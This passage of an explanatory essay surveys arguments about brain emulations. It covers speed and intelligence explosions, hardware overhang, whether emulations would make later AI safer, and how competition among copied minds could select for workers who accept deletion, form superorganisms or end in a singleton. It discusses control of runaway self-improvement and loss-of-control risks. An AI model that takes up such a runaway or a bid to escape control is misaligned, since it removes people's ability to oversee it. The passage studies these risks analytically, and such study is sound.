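The series also leaves out manufacturing time. Suppose a factory takes half a year to make each new generation of computers, however fast the engineers think. The total after n doublings is then 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/2 years.

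| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years without factory time | Years with factory time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 1 million | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 4.0 | 54.0 |

Every doubling now takes at least six months, so the speed never becomes infinite. It would still grow quickly, settling into one doubling every six months until it reached physical limits. But engineers running 1,024 times faster than humans would wait 512 subjective years for each new machine.

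They would presumably spend some of those centuries improving the factory. If they cut manufacturing time by 10% in each generation, total factory time would be five years, and the finite limit would return at nine years instead of four. If manufacturing could never take less than a week, the limit would disappear again, though speed would double roughly every week. Chip making involves heating, etching and depositing materials, so there is almost certainly some minimum time, which would rule out infinite speed but still allow a very rapid rise.

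Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's version relied on more researchers, not faster ones. He assumed that computing becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that a fixed yearly budget buys artificial ones. These make computing cheaper, so the next year's budget buys more of them. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human community counted as 1, x the computing a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending. Then

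dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where A is 0.1733, so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c², the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if, at the starting price, each year's budget would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human community. With ten times the budget it takes less than five years, and with a tenth of the budget about 22. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely.

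His version suits emulations because it works even if nobody can run a brain faster than real time. But it leaves out manufacturing, since research lowers prices immediately in its equations.

Human engineers already use computers to design better computers, and this hasn't caused runaway improvement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future. He doubts that chips would then improve ten times faster. The engineers would have better tools but would think no faster. Emulated engineers would also think faster, which would remove that bottleneck, but the factory would still be one.

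### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
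3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise applies only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Brain emulation is one of his main reasons for accepting the first premise, but he thinks it supports the second much more weakly. A programmer can usually improve a program, but emulating a brain more accurately makes the copy more faithful without making it more intelligent. Emulations would therefore need another route to greater intelligence. They might edit themselves, or use their speed and numbers to design a different kind of AI.

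The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

A simple recurrence shows how much depends on this. Let each generation's gain be r times the previous one:

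gₙ₊₁ = r × gₙ

If r is below 1, the gains add up to at most g₁ / (1 − r). If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The table assumes that the original mind scores 100 on some scale of ability and that the first generation gains 10 points.

| r | Total gain after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 634 | 1,000 |
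| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 1.4 million | None |

Self-improvement that eventually levels off can still produce large gains first. At r = 0.99 there is no explosion, but the mind ends up with eleven times its original score. After ten generations, an observer could hardly tell that case from r = 1.

Nobody knows r for brain editing, and it would probably change as the editing continued. It could well start above 1. In the earlier example with a thousand edited copies, a team that learned enough about the brain to halve the harm from its average edit would raise its gain per round from 0.3 units to 1.3. Slightly better brain scientists might therefore achieve much larger gains. But r would fall as they used up the edits easiest to find.

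Chalmers expects good returns. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and argues that a fairly small difference in design ability determined who could invent the computer. This shows that small differences in ability can have large effects, but not that a mind 10% better than Turing could design one 10% better again. The gains might also be too narrow to matter much. A mind that became very good at editing brains might be no better at diplomacy, although Chalmers suspects it could design another mind that was better at diplomacy.

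### Design effort against resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. If the system becomes capable enough to do most of the design work itself, every gain in its intelligence also increases optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially.

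Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further improvement, may rise with intelligence. Suppose doubling a mind's intelligence doubles both the effort it can put into improving itself and the effort each improvement takes. The ratio stays the same, so intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, a mind with four times the intelligence improves twice as fast. Growth keeps accelerating, but it is slower than exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises faster than intelligence, growth slows down. Intelligence could become infinite in a finite time only if recalcitrance fell as the mind improved.

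Bostrom uses emulations as one example of rising recalcitrance, although Benthall writes that he doesn't mention it. Bostrom expects the first emulation to be very hard to make. Recalcitrance would then plummet, because the remaining work would mostly involve changing software. Programmers could simplify the neuron models, adjust the number of neurons and scan people with other talents. Recalcitrance would later rise again as they ran out of easy changes. So the two disagree mainly about how far a mind could get before improvement became hard.

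Benthall's second argument concerns prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A mind could improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and their speed depends on hardware. A mind has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions before it has any evidence, and it has to get data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a mind can't improve very far by rewriting its own software, though he calls this "not a decisive argument".

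The limits are real, but they may be a long way off. People calculate far from perfectly, so an emulation might improve enormously before it reached the first limit. The need for data is a weaker objection when an emulation is trying to edit itself than when it is trying to discover new physics or predict elections, because it can collect data about its own brain by running copies on the same computers, without building any equipment.

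### What AI research can tell us

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, which provides some evidence of how strong such a loop can be. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the loop with two rates of return, one for capability and one for efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. An efficiency return of 1.2, for example, would mean that each doubling of the total research effort so far produced 1.2 doublings in efficiency.

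Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold and very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

These figures don't apply directly to emulations. From the first day, an emulated scientist could do all the thinking a human scientist can, so efficiency would be the main constraint. Engineers could raise efficiency by leaving out unnecessary detail, such as ion channels, but they could remove only so much before they had to change how the mind works.

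Tadepalli also leaves out the computing that experiments use, which is the focus of Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If research needs both thinking and experiments, and more of one can't make up for too little of the other, self-improvement stalls once researchers have more ideas than they can test. An emulation project with a fixed number of computers would face this problem because every machine that runs a test copy is unavailable to the researchers who invent the edits.

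### How long one round would take

The next table compares the same work at human speed and at 1,000 times real time. It assumes the project has enough computers to run all the minds involved. The figures for chips are rough.

| Step | At human speed | At 1,000 times real time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an edit (two years of thought) | 2 years | 18 hours |
| Testing copies for a subjective month | 1 month | 44 minutes |
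| Testing copies for ten subjective years | 10 years | 3.7 days |
| Compiling a large program | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Making a batch of advanced chips | 3 months | 3 months |
| Building a chip factory | 3 years | 3 years |
| Following living patients for a year | 1 year | 1 year |

A loop that only edited software could therefore complete a round in less than a day, or in under a week with long tests. A loop that needed new chips would take at least months, and one that needed new factories would take years. But the software loop would have a fixed supply of computers, so it could run away only if the edits alone kept r at 1 or above.

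The need for new biological data could also slow improvement. If the edits depended on something the original scans had missed, such as how a particular receptor works, researchers would have to study living tissue, where processes run only at biological speed. These delays would probably be common in the early rounds, while researchers were still discovering what their model of the brain had left out.

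### Hardware overhang

Emulations could also jump ahead suddenly without improving themselves. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when somebody finishes the software for the first one. Owners could then divert those computers to the new system and quickly run many copies of it.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarises a talk he gave with Shulman on why it matters when the software for human-level AI arrives. If it arrives early, the first such AI will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They won't have enough left to run more copies, so growth can be no faster than the supply of new hardware allows. If the software arrives late, computers will have become much cheaper. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software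 arrives twenty years after the hardware was good enough. The money that would once have run one mind at human speed can then run about a thousand copies, or one mind a thousand times faster.

Sandberg notes that the same thing could happen with emulations if neuroscience developed most slowly. So far it has, since recording lags far behind computing. But if an emulation needs 10^25 operations a second, sufficient computing power could still come last, and the start would be gradual.

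The spare computers are unlikely to be idle. Their owners would switch them to emulations only if emulations were more valuable than whatever was already running. By then, that might be other AI systems that do similar work with far less computing power.

An overhang can also be used only once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, makes this point about AI in general and adds that developers will probably have used up most of the overhang before reaching human level. That early use seems less likely with emulations, because a weak AI can earn money for its owners and justify buying more computers, while half an emulated brain may be useless. Still, going from one copy to a thousand doesn't by itself make the next jump easier.

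### Emulation as a step towards other AI

Salamon and Shulman see emulation as an unstable, transitional stage. Salamon argues that if human researchers can eventually design general AI, emulated researchers can do it sooner. A world with emulations would therefore develop other AI unless somebody stopped the research permanently. She lists four possible stable outcomes: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, or human extinction.

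She thinks emulations would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, mainly because they could give careful people more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. A project with the same lead in brain emulation that ran its researchers at 1,000 times real time would give them 4,000 subjective years to work out how to make AI safe.

Computers would also seem slower to emulations, which Salamon counts as an advantage. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they were experimenting with wouldn't seem to get any faster.

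But slow computers would hold up the safety work as well. If training an experimental AI took three months, it would feel like 250 years to the researchers, and they could complete only 16 such runs in sequence in four calendar years. In the same period they would have 4,000 years for mathematics and argument. That extra time could be decisive if AI safety is mostly a matter of theory, but the gain would be much smaller if it depends on building systems and seeing how they go wrong.

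The plan also requires a lot of hardware. Running a thousand researchers at that speed would take at least 10^24 useful operations a second, which is the theoretical peak of about 10,000 clusters like xAI's Colossus. So the long lead is realistic only with a large hardware overhang, which would also let a less careful project move very fast.

### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom mainly worries that this strategy would put people through two dangerous transitions instead of one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, he thinks starting with emulations would probably lower the risk of the first transition. But if people or emulations later built a more capable AI, they would have to survive that transition too, and the effect on the total risk is unclear.

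Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. For the strategy to reduce the total risk, emulations would have to cut the later risk from AI to below about 11%. If they cut it only to 15%, the total would be 23.5%, which is worse than having no emulations.

Bostrom gives several reasons why the second transition might be safer. It should be less explosive, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous when the new AI appeared. They would also be closer to it in ability than ordinary humans are, which should make it easier to control. And emulation would extend the leading project's head start. But he also notes that people are often not very nice, and that nobody has much idea how modified emulations would behave.

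80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, adds in emulation's favour that society should get some warning, because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as roundworms before humans. It concludes that work to speed up emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the work makes emulation much more likely to come first.

The second condition is harder to meet. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected emulations, if anyone ever makes them, to come in the distant future or after general AI. Salamon was already unsure in her talk whether emulation could come first, and she considered using a partly controlled AI to develop it. AI now looks more likely to come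 before emulation. In that case emulations couldn't make the first transition safer, though they might still help people keep up afterwards.

### What could slow the process down?

**Slow generations.** The ten subjective years of self-study suggested earlier would also give testers time to watch each new version. If the emulations ran at 100 times real time, ten rounds would take about a year. As before, this works only if everyone waits, because a rival could run more than a hundred quick rounds in the time one careful round takes.

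How much that matters depends on r. With r at 0.5 and a first gain of 10 points, the rival would gain 20 points over its hundred rounds, while the careful project would gain 10. With r at 1.1, the rival would gain over a million. So a cautious project can wait without falling far behind when returns diminish quickly, but it falls furthest behind when a runaway is possible. Since nobody would know r in advance, each side might rush just in case.

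**Stopping at modest enhancement.** A project could make minds slightly better than the best humans, stop editing, and put them to work on AI safety. This requires agreement on where to stop, which is difficult without a good measure of intelligence. It also requires agreement on what the enhanced minds may do next, because they could design another kind of AI without any further editing.

Chalmers thinks missing or contrary motives are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and that very intelligent systems might see that creating successors was against their interests and choose not to. But a single system that badly wanted successors could be enough to restart the process. Chalmers thinks it would probably succeed if it came first, while a later one might face others capable of stopping it. So to prevent an explosion, the first enhanced minds would need to be cautious and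 strong enough to restrain the rest.

**Regulation.** Governments could license brain editing and limit how many copies a project runs. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) suggests review boards that would judge the safety of each project. Inspectors could look for the computers needed to test a thousand fast copies, which would be hard to hide today. Hiding them would become easier as computers improved or engineers found ways to run a brain with less computing power.

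Every country with enough computers would have to take part, and competition would tempt them to leave. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. It contrasts this with the first nuclear test, which went ahead only after calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below a very small limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton.

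**Monopoly.** A single organisation with the only working emulations could set its own pace, so this brake needs the least agreement once it is in place. It is harder to establish, because rivals would have to trust the organisation not to use its lead against them, or be unable to stop it. The organisation would also have to guard its files, since one successful theft would end the monopoly. An emulation of 8,000 terabytes would take about a week to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, which would slow a thief. Without a rival or regulator to check its work, the organisation could still start a runaway by mistake.

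## What would competition among copied minds select for?

Even if every project stopped editing minds, the population of emulations could still change in ways nobody had chosen, because people would copy some minds more often than others. The minds they copied most would become typical, and they would not have to be more intelligent than the humans they came from.

### Why copying pushes wages down

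In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for its own computer.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to run an emulated lawyer for a subjective year, and lawyers earn $100,000. A copy could repay its loan and still live well, so investors would lend money for more copies. Each new copy would compete for work and push the wage down, and the copying would stop only when the wage was close to $10,000. It would make little difference if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied, because a few willing ones could fill the market, provided there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up. There would be more lawyers than before, but many of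 them would be copies of one person, and many of the previous lawyers would have lost their jobs.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage in each type of job would be the cost of the computers, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and there are 10,000 trained copies, training adds $100 to each copy's wage. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once people have scanned 1,000 humans and found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds. He expects most of the money to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, and he calls all the copies of one person a clan.

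Wages might rise before they fell. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only the few jobs they are best at, which makes human workers more productive. Wages can fall later, once machines do most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about general AI. If production needs something scarce that investment can't quickly increase, such as land, each extra worker adds less than the last. Wages could then fall below what a human needs to live. An emulation could survive on less because it needs only a computer.

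Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which is no longer true. If an AI system could do the lawyer's work more cheaply, nobody would copy her to practise law, and his economic analysis would apply only to jobs in which emulations were still worth the cost of their hardware.

### What a 1% advantage can do

Suppose one kind of emulation multiplies 1% faster than another in each cycle of copying. After n cycles, its numbers relative to its rival's have grown by a factor of 1.01ⁿ, which reaches 2 when

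n = ln 2 / ln 1.01 ≈ 70

If the two kinds start equally common, the faster one makes up two thirds of the total after 70 cycles, 80% after 140 and 99% after about 460. The next table also shows how long a very rare variant would take to become as common as its rival.

| Advantage per cycle | Cycles to double relative to the rival | Cycles to go from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 13,800 |
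| 1% | 70 | 1,390 |
| 10% | 7 | 145 |

At 25 years to a generation, 70 cycles take humans 1,750 years. If companies decided every month which emulations to copy, 70 cycles would take less than six years, and if they decided every day, ten weeks. The total population wouldn't have to grow, because with a fixed supply of computers, the faster-growing kind would take over machines that had been running the slower-growing one.

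Selection requires differences between minds, and these would exist even without editing. The people scanned would differ, and copies of the same person would diverge as they had different experiences. An advantage of 1% could come from needing slightly less rest, accepting slightly lower pay or objecting slightly less to deletion.

Hanson expects values to change very quickly, because investors would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. He expects the winners to be those who earn the most in the long run from their spending on copies, skills and leisure. They would give up "frills", his word for consumption that doesn't pay for itself in productivity. Those too shy about copying would fall behind. Those who copied themselves just because they liked the company would multiply at first, then fall behind in both wealth and numbers, so he doesn't expect emulations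 to become as poor as possible.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks this undermines Hanson's picture of a recognisably human society. He asks why employers who could choose a handful of people to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Such people already exist, so employers would only need to be able to scan them to test Caplan's claim.

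### The case for superorganisms

Shulman argues that competition would also favour superorganisms, groups of copied minds whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. He notes that people work much better at some times than at others, so an owner could save an emulation when she was at her best, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. For a longer job, the owner could have one copy read the background material, then save that copy and use the new snapshot for the remaining tasks.

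Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by Scott Alexander, gives the example of a surgeon whose patients today have nothing to do with yesterday's. She sleeps once, and every later shift starts from her state the next morning. An employer could even send one emulation on holiday every day and make a thousand copies of her each morning. The copies would work for 24 hours before the employer deleted them, and each would remember a life of almost constant holiday.

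Shulman thinks running copies from a snapshot of a rested mind might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Part of this gain comes from not spending computer time on rest. An emulation that works eight hours a day uses a third of its computer's time for work, so a computer that ran only working copies would get three times as many working hours. With a twelve-hour day, the gain would be twofold. Hanson also expects savings of a factor of two or three from such short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, but he points out that they lose the chance to learn from their work.

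The method works only if the copies accept deletion, since a copy who wanted to live might try to escape at the end of her shift. Shulman expects some people to accept it readily, either because they see it as mere forgetting or because they care more about a cause than about themselves. A soldier prepared to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even a selfish emulation has a reason to make her copies unselfish towards each other, because if she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

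Copies that accept deletion could also trust one another unusually well. A group could test one snapshot thoroughly, start all its workers from it and delete them before their values had time to change. Such a group could keep a trade secret among a million members. Its members could also agree not to make so many copies that their wages fell, and keep that agreement without a court to enforce it.

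The last step is selection. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group that gets slightly more work out of each computer can pay slightly more for computers. Emulations who depend on wages and insist on living longer then can't afford to run. A country could forbid these practices, but Shulman expects economies of emulations to double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed the practices might soon be far more powerful than its neighbours.

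Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat those deaths as routine deletion and replace its members once it had built new computers. If its economy doubled every month, it would recover its numbers in a little over three months. However, the retaliation would presumably also destroy factories and power stations, and even a group that didn't fear death would have reason to fear losing them.

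### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that cooperation can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that groups need shared values to get them. He writes that throughout biology and history, successful systems have enforced much more loyalty on small scales than on large ones. For example, the parts of one brain share more than the members of a species do, and a team or a firm shares more than a nation does.

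Hanson also doubts that a group could keep its values fixed while its members learned. Shulman's argument is most plausible if a mind's values are like a small file that stays the same while the rest of the mind adapts. Hanson thinks values may be hard to separate from everything else, so members who adapted to different jobs would drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Deleting every member after a short time would avoid the drift, but it would also lose what they had learned.

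A group that needed experts in fifty trades, for example, could copy one trusted snapshot fifty times and have fifty mediocre experts, or it could train fifty specialists and retest each one's loyalty afterward. It couldn't merge the specialists into a single mind with all their skills, because nobody knows how to combine what different copies have learned.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. This would select for minds that accept such deals peacefully, but it wouldn't require them to be devoted to a group. The courts needed for this would have to exist anyway to stop copies of other people from stealing or enslaving them. He adds that evolution has already made humans good at loyal teamwork,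 so making them even better at it would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

The two agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepts that all the workers who do some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would find it a little easier to cooperate. He goes further in *The Age of Em*, published later, where he expects spurs to do most of the work and clans to be more trusting than families or identical twins. He also expects most emulations to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they have chosen not to remember.

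Hanson and Shulman still disagree about how large such groups would become. Hanson expects many clans that trade with one another, while Shulman thinks superorganisms could eventually combine into a single world order. In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a commenter objected that the parts of a large system could pool their knowledge because light travels fast and information is easy to share. Hanson replied that he meant only that nobody could perfectly predict one part by looking at the others. That is a weak claim, and a group could tolerate a few rebels. But the fifty specialists couldn't acquire each other's skills just by communicating, so Hanson has the stronger argument about size, at least while nobody can merge minds. His reply gives much less reason to doubt that competition would favour people who accept deletion, and he expects that it would.

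### Would play and consciousness survive?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two bleak outcomes that this kind of competition could produce if it went on for long enough. He presents both as possibilities that nobody has good grounds to dismiss. In one, which he calls All-Work-And-No-Fun, the emulations remain conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship, because the fittest mind is one that does dull work without a break.

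The other begins with emulations who rent abilities from outside. Someone who can rent an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic. She might then rent a language module, and later an executive module to make her personal decisions. Emulations who preferred to do their own thinking would be less efficient and would gradually be displaced. The economy might end up consisting of modules joined in whatever combinations worked best, with no conscious minds left in it. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, which could be rich and technologically advanced but would have nobody in it to benefit.

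This outcome depends on two unknowns. The first is whether modules from different brains could work together. Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, in which case whole minds of roughly human size could remain the most efficient arrangement. The second is whether the combinations would be conscious, which no existing theory can settle.

Play might survive if it helped emulations show off their abilities. A peacock's tail is a burden, so it shows that the peacock is fit enough to carry it. People may tell jokes and write poetry partly for similar reasons. But Bostrom notes that many such displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations would reproduce by copying. An emulation could also pay an auditor to certify its abilities by inspecting its mind, much as banks today judge a customer's wealth by financial statements rather than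 by an expensive watch. And some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth saving.

Hanson's own picture is much more cheerful. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, he writes that emulations, which he calls ems, would remember a past, have friends and lovers, and feel happy, tired or proud. They would work hard for at least half of their waking hours, but in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or disease, and most would love their jobs. He concludes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Their approval may not be very reassuring, since competition would have favoured people who approved of such a life.

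Hanson's optimism depends on early emulations being hard to change. He allows for a limited set of tweaks and for some brain regions growing or shrinking. He thinks emulations might lose some inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but probably wouldn't lose any major human capacity completely. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), Rafal Smigrodzki objected that brains are modular and grow from a fairly small number of principles, so engineers could learn to rebuild them. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes can already bypass several parts of the nervous system and move a limb. Hanson replied that this didn't show brains were any more modular than ordinary software, and that programmers have only limited success in making old software flexible again.

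Scott Alexander expects employers to find enough tweaks anyway. *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to Alexander's review, quotes his prediction that drugs and the digital equivalent of lobotomy would leave emulations thinking about nothing but work. Hanson answers that much of what looks like waste is useful, because workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form relationships. He therefore thinks the best workers would keep most of their human habits.

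However, breaks and daydreams would survive selection only as long as nobody finds a way to provide the same benefits with less computing. A commenter on the same post points out that if researchers found an edit that let an emulation do the same work with 10% less computing, they could license it for 5% of the wages in a whole industry. By the table above, an edit that let its users multiply 10% faster would take only 145 cycles to spread from one in a million to half of the population.

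Hanson says the period he describes might last only a year or two, and that something stranger may follow. His forecast is therefore compatible in principle with Bostrom's, since the minds could stay human for the first two years and change later. But at 1,000 times real time, two years would seem like 2,000 years to the emulations, and anyone hoping to intervene before the change would have very little time.

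### Stolen minds and stolen computers

Trained minds are attractive to thieves because stolen copies provide cheap labour. A company that spends $1 million on training a lawyer must recover the money from her wages, but a thief who copies her pays only for hardware. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies enslaved in hidden places. He suggested that some emulations would prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroyed the brain if anyone broke in.

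Bostrom and Shulman write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that pirating such software could amount to kidnapping. They also expect theft to make war more tempting. An army that massacres a human population destroys a workforce it might have exploited, but an attacker that hacks a country of emulations could replace them with its own copies and keep the computers running.

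Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, therefore link the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time. It is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal, because a group that seizes computers can immediately fill them with copies of its own people.

Whether developers should publish their methods also depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, open development seems safer, presumably because no single group would have the only emulations and outsiders could check the software for faults. If they can't, publishing the methods would let thieves use stolen processors to run emulated workers or soldiers. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think computers can be made secure.

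People might not use secure computers even if they could. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that it was technically feasible to build systems that were encrypted at every level, but that in practice nobody did, because they were less convenient. Cloud servers decrypted data to process it. Since then, cloud companies have started to sell processors that keep data encrypted in memory, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protection. An emulation would be exposed to these weaknesses whenever it was awake, because its data would be in use.

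Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, before a large hardware overhang built up. Computers have become much faster since they wrote, so some of that advantage is gone. They suggest, less confidently, that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

### What could stop the process?

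**Law.** Governments could ban copying, but Hanson argues that without a world government, some country would eventually allow it. By delaying copying, a ban would also add to the hardware overhang and give the first clans a bigger advantage. He prefers a tax on emulations and their copies, with the money going to people who lose their jobs. This would tax emulations, who would be poorer per person, to pay relatively rich humans. He also warns that heavy taxes, or treating emulations as property, could provoke a revolt.

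A tax could also favour particular kinds of mind. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourced thought and subsidising minds that still enjoy their lives. A guaranteed income would be harder to provide. If one recipient and all her copies doubled in number every month, there would be over a million of them after twenty months. Any such scheme would therefore have to limit copying. To enforce the limit, governments would have to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would look at everything, report only whether a crime was taking place and then forget the visit. This would protect privacy if people could verify that the inspector worked as promised, but a government that controlled its design could use it to spy on everyone.

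**Ownership of copies.** The law could instead give every emulation the right to decide whether anyone copies her. This would outlaw piracy, and Hanson expects low wages to leave little profit in slavery anyway. But selection would continue, because emulations who agree to be copied will outnumber those who refuse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consent. A minimum standard of living for copies would limit this, though countries with lower standards could undercut the rest.

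Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control this selection in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code. A single country could protect less productive ways of life within its borders, but it would lose ground to countries that didn't, so selection would continue between countries. A singleton would have no outside competitors. When a commenter on Shulman's paper suggested a monopolies commission to break up groups that grew too large, another replied that a commission with that much power would itself be a singleton.

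Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. Rival states could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory, restrict them to short public messages and regularly restore them to an earlier snapshot, so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. The same methods could staff a police force with one loyal officer for every resident. He accepts that this could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Unlike human guards, guards restored from snapshots would never age or change their minds, so they would be unlikely to turn against a dictator. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early on, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

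Shulman more modestly suggests selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence before competition begins. Bostrom doubts that anyone could keep ruthless minds out forever, because growth, learning and new combinations of modules could produce them later. But keeping them rare at the start would delay their spread. If one mind in a million were ruthless and such minds had a 1% advantage in each round of copying, they would need 1,390 rounds to reach half the population. That would take 116 years if people chose which minds to copy once a month, and less than four if they chose every day.
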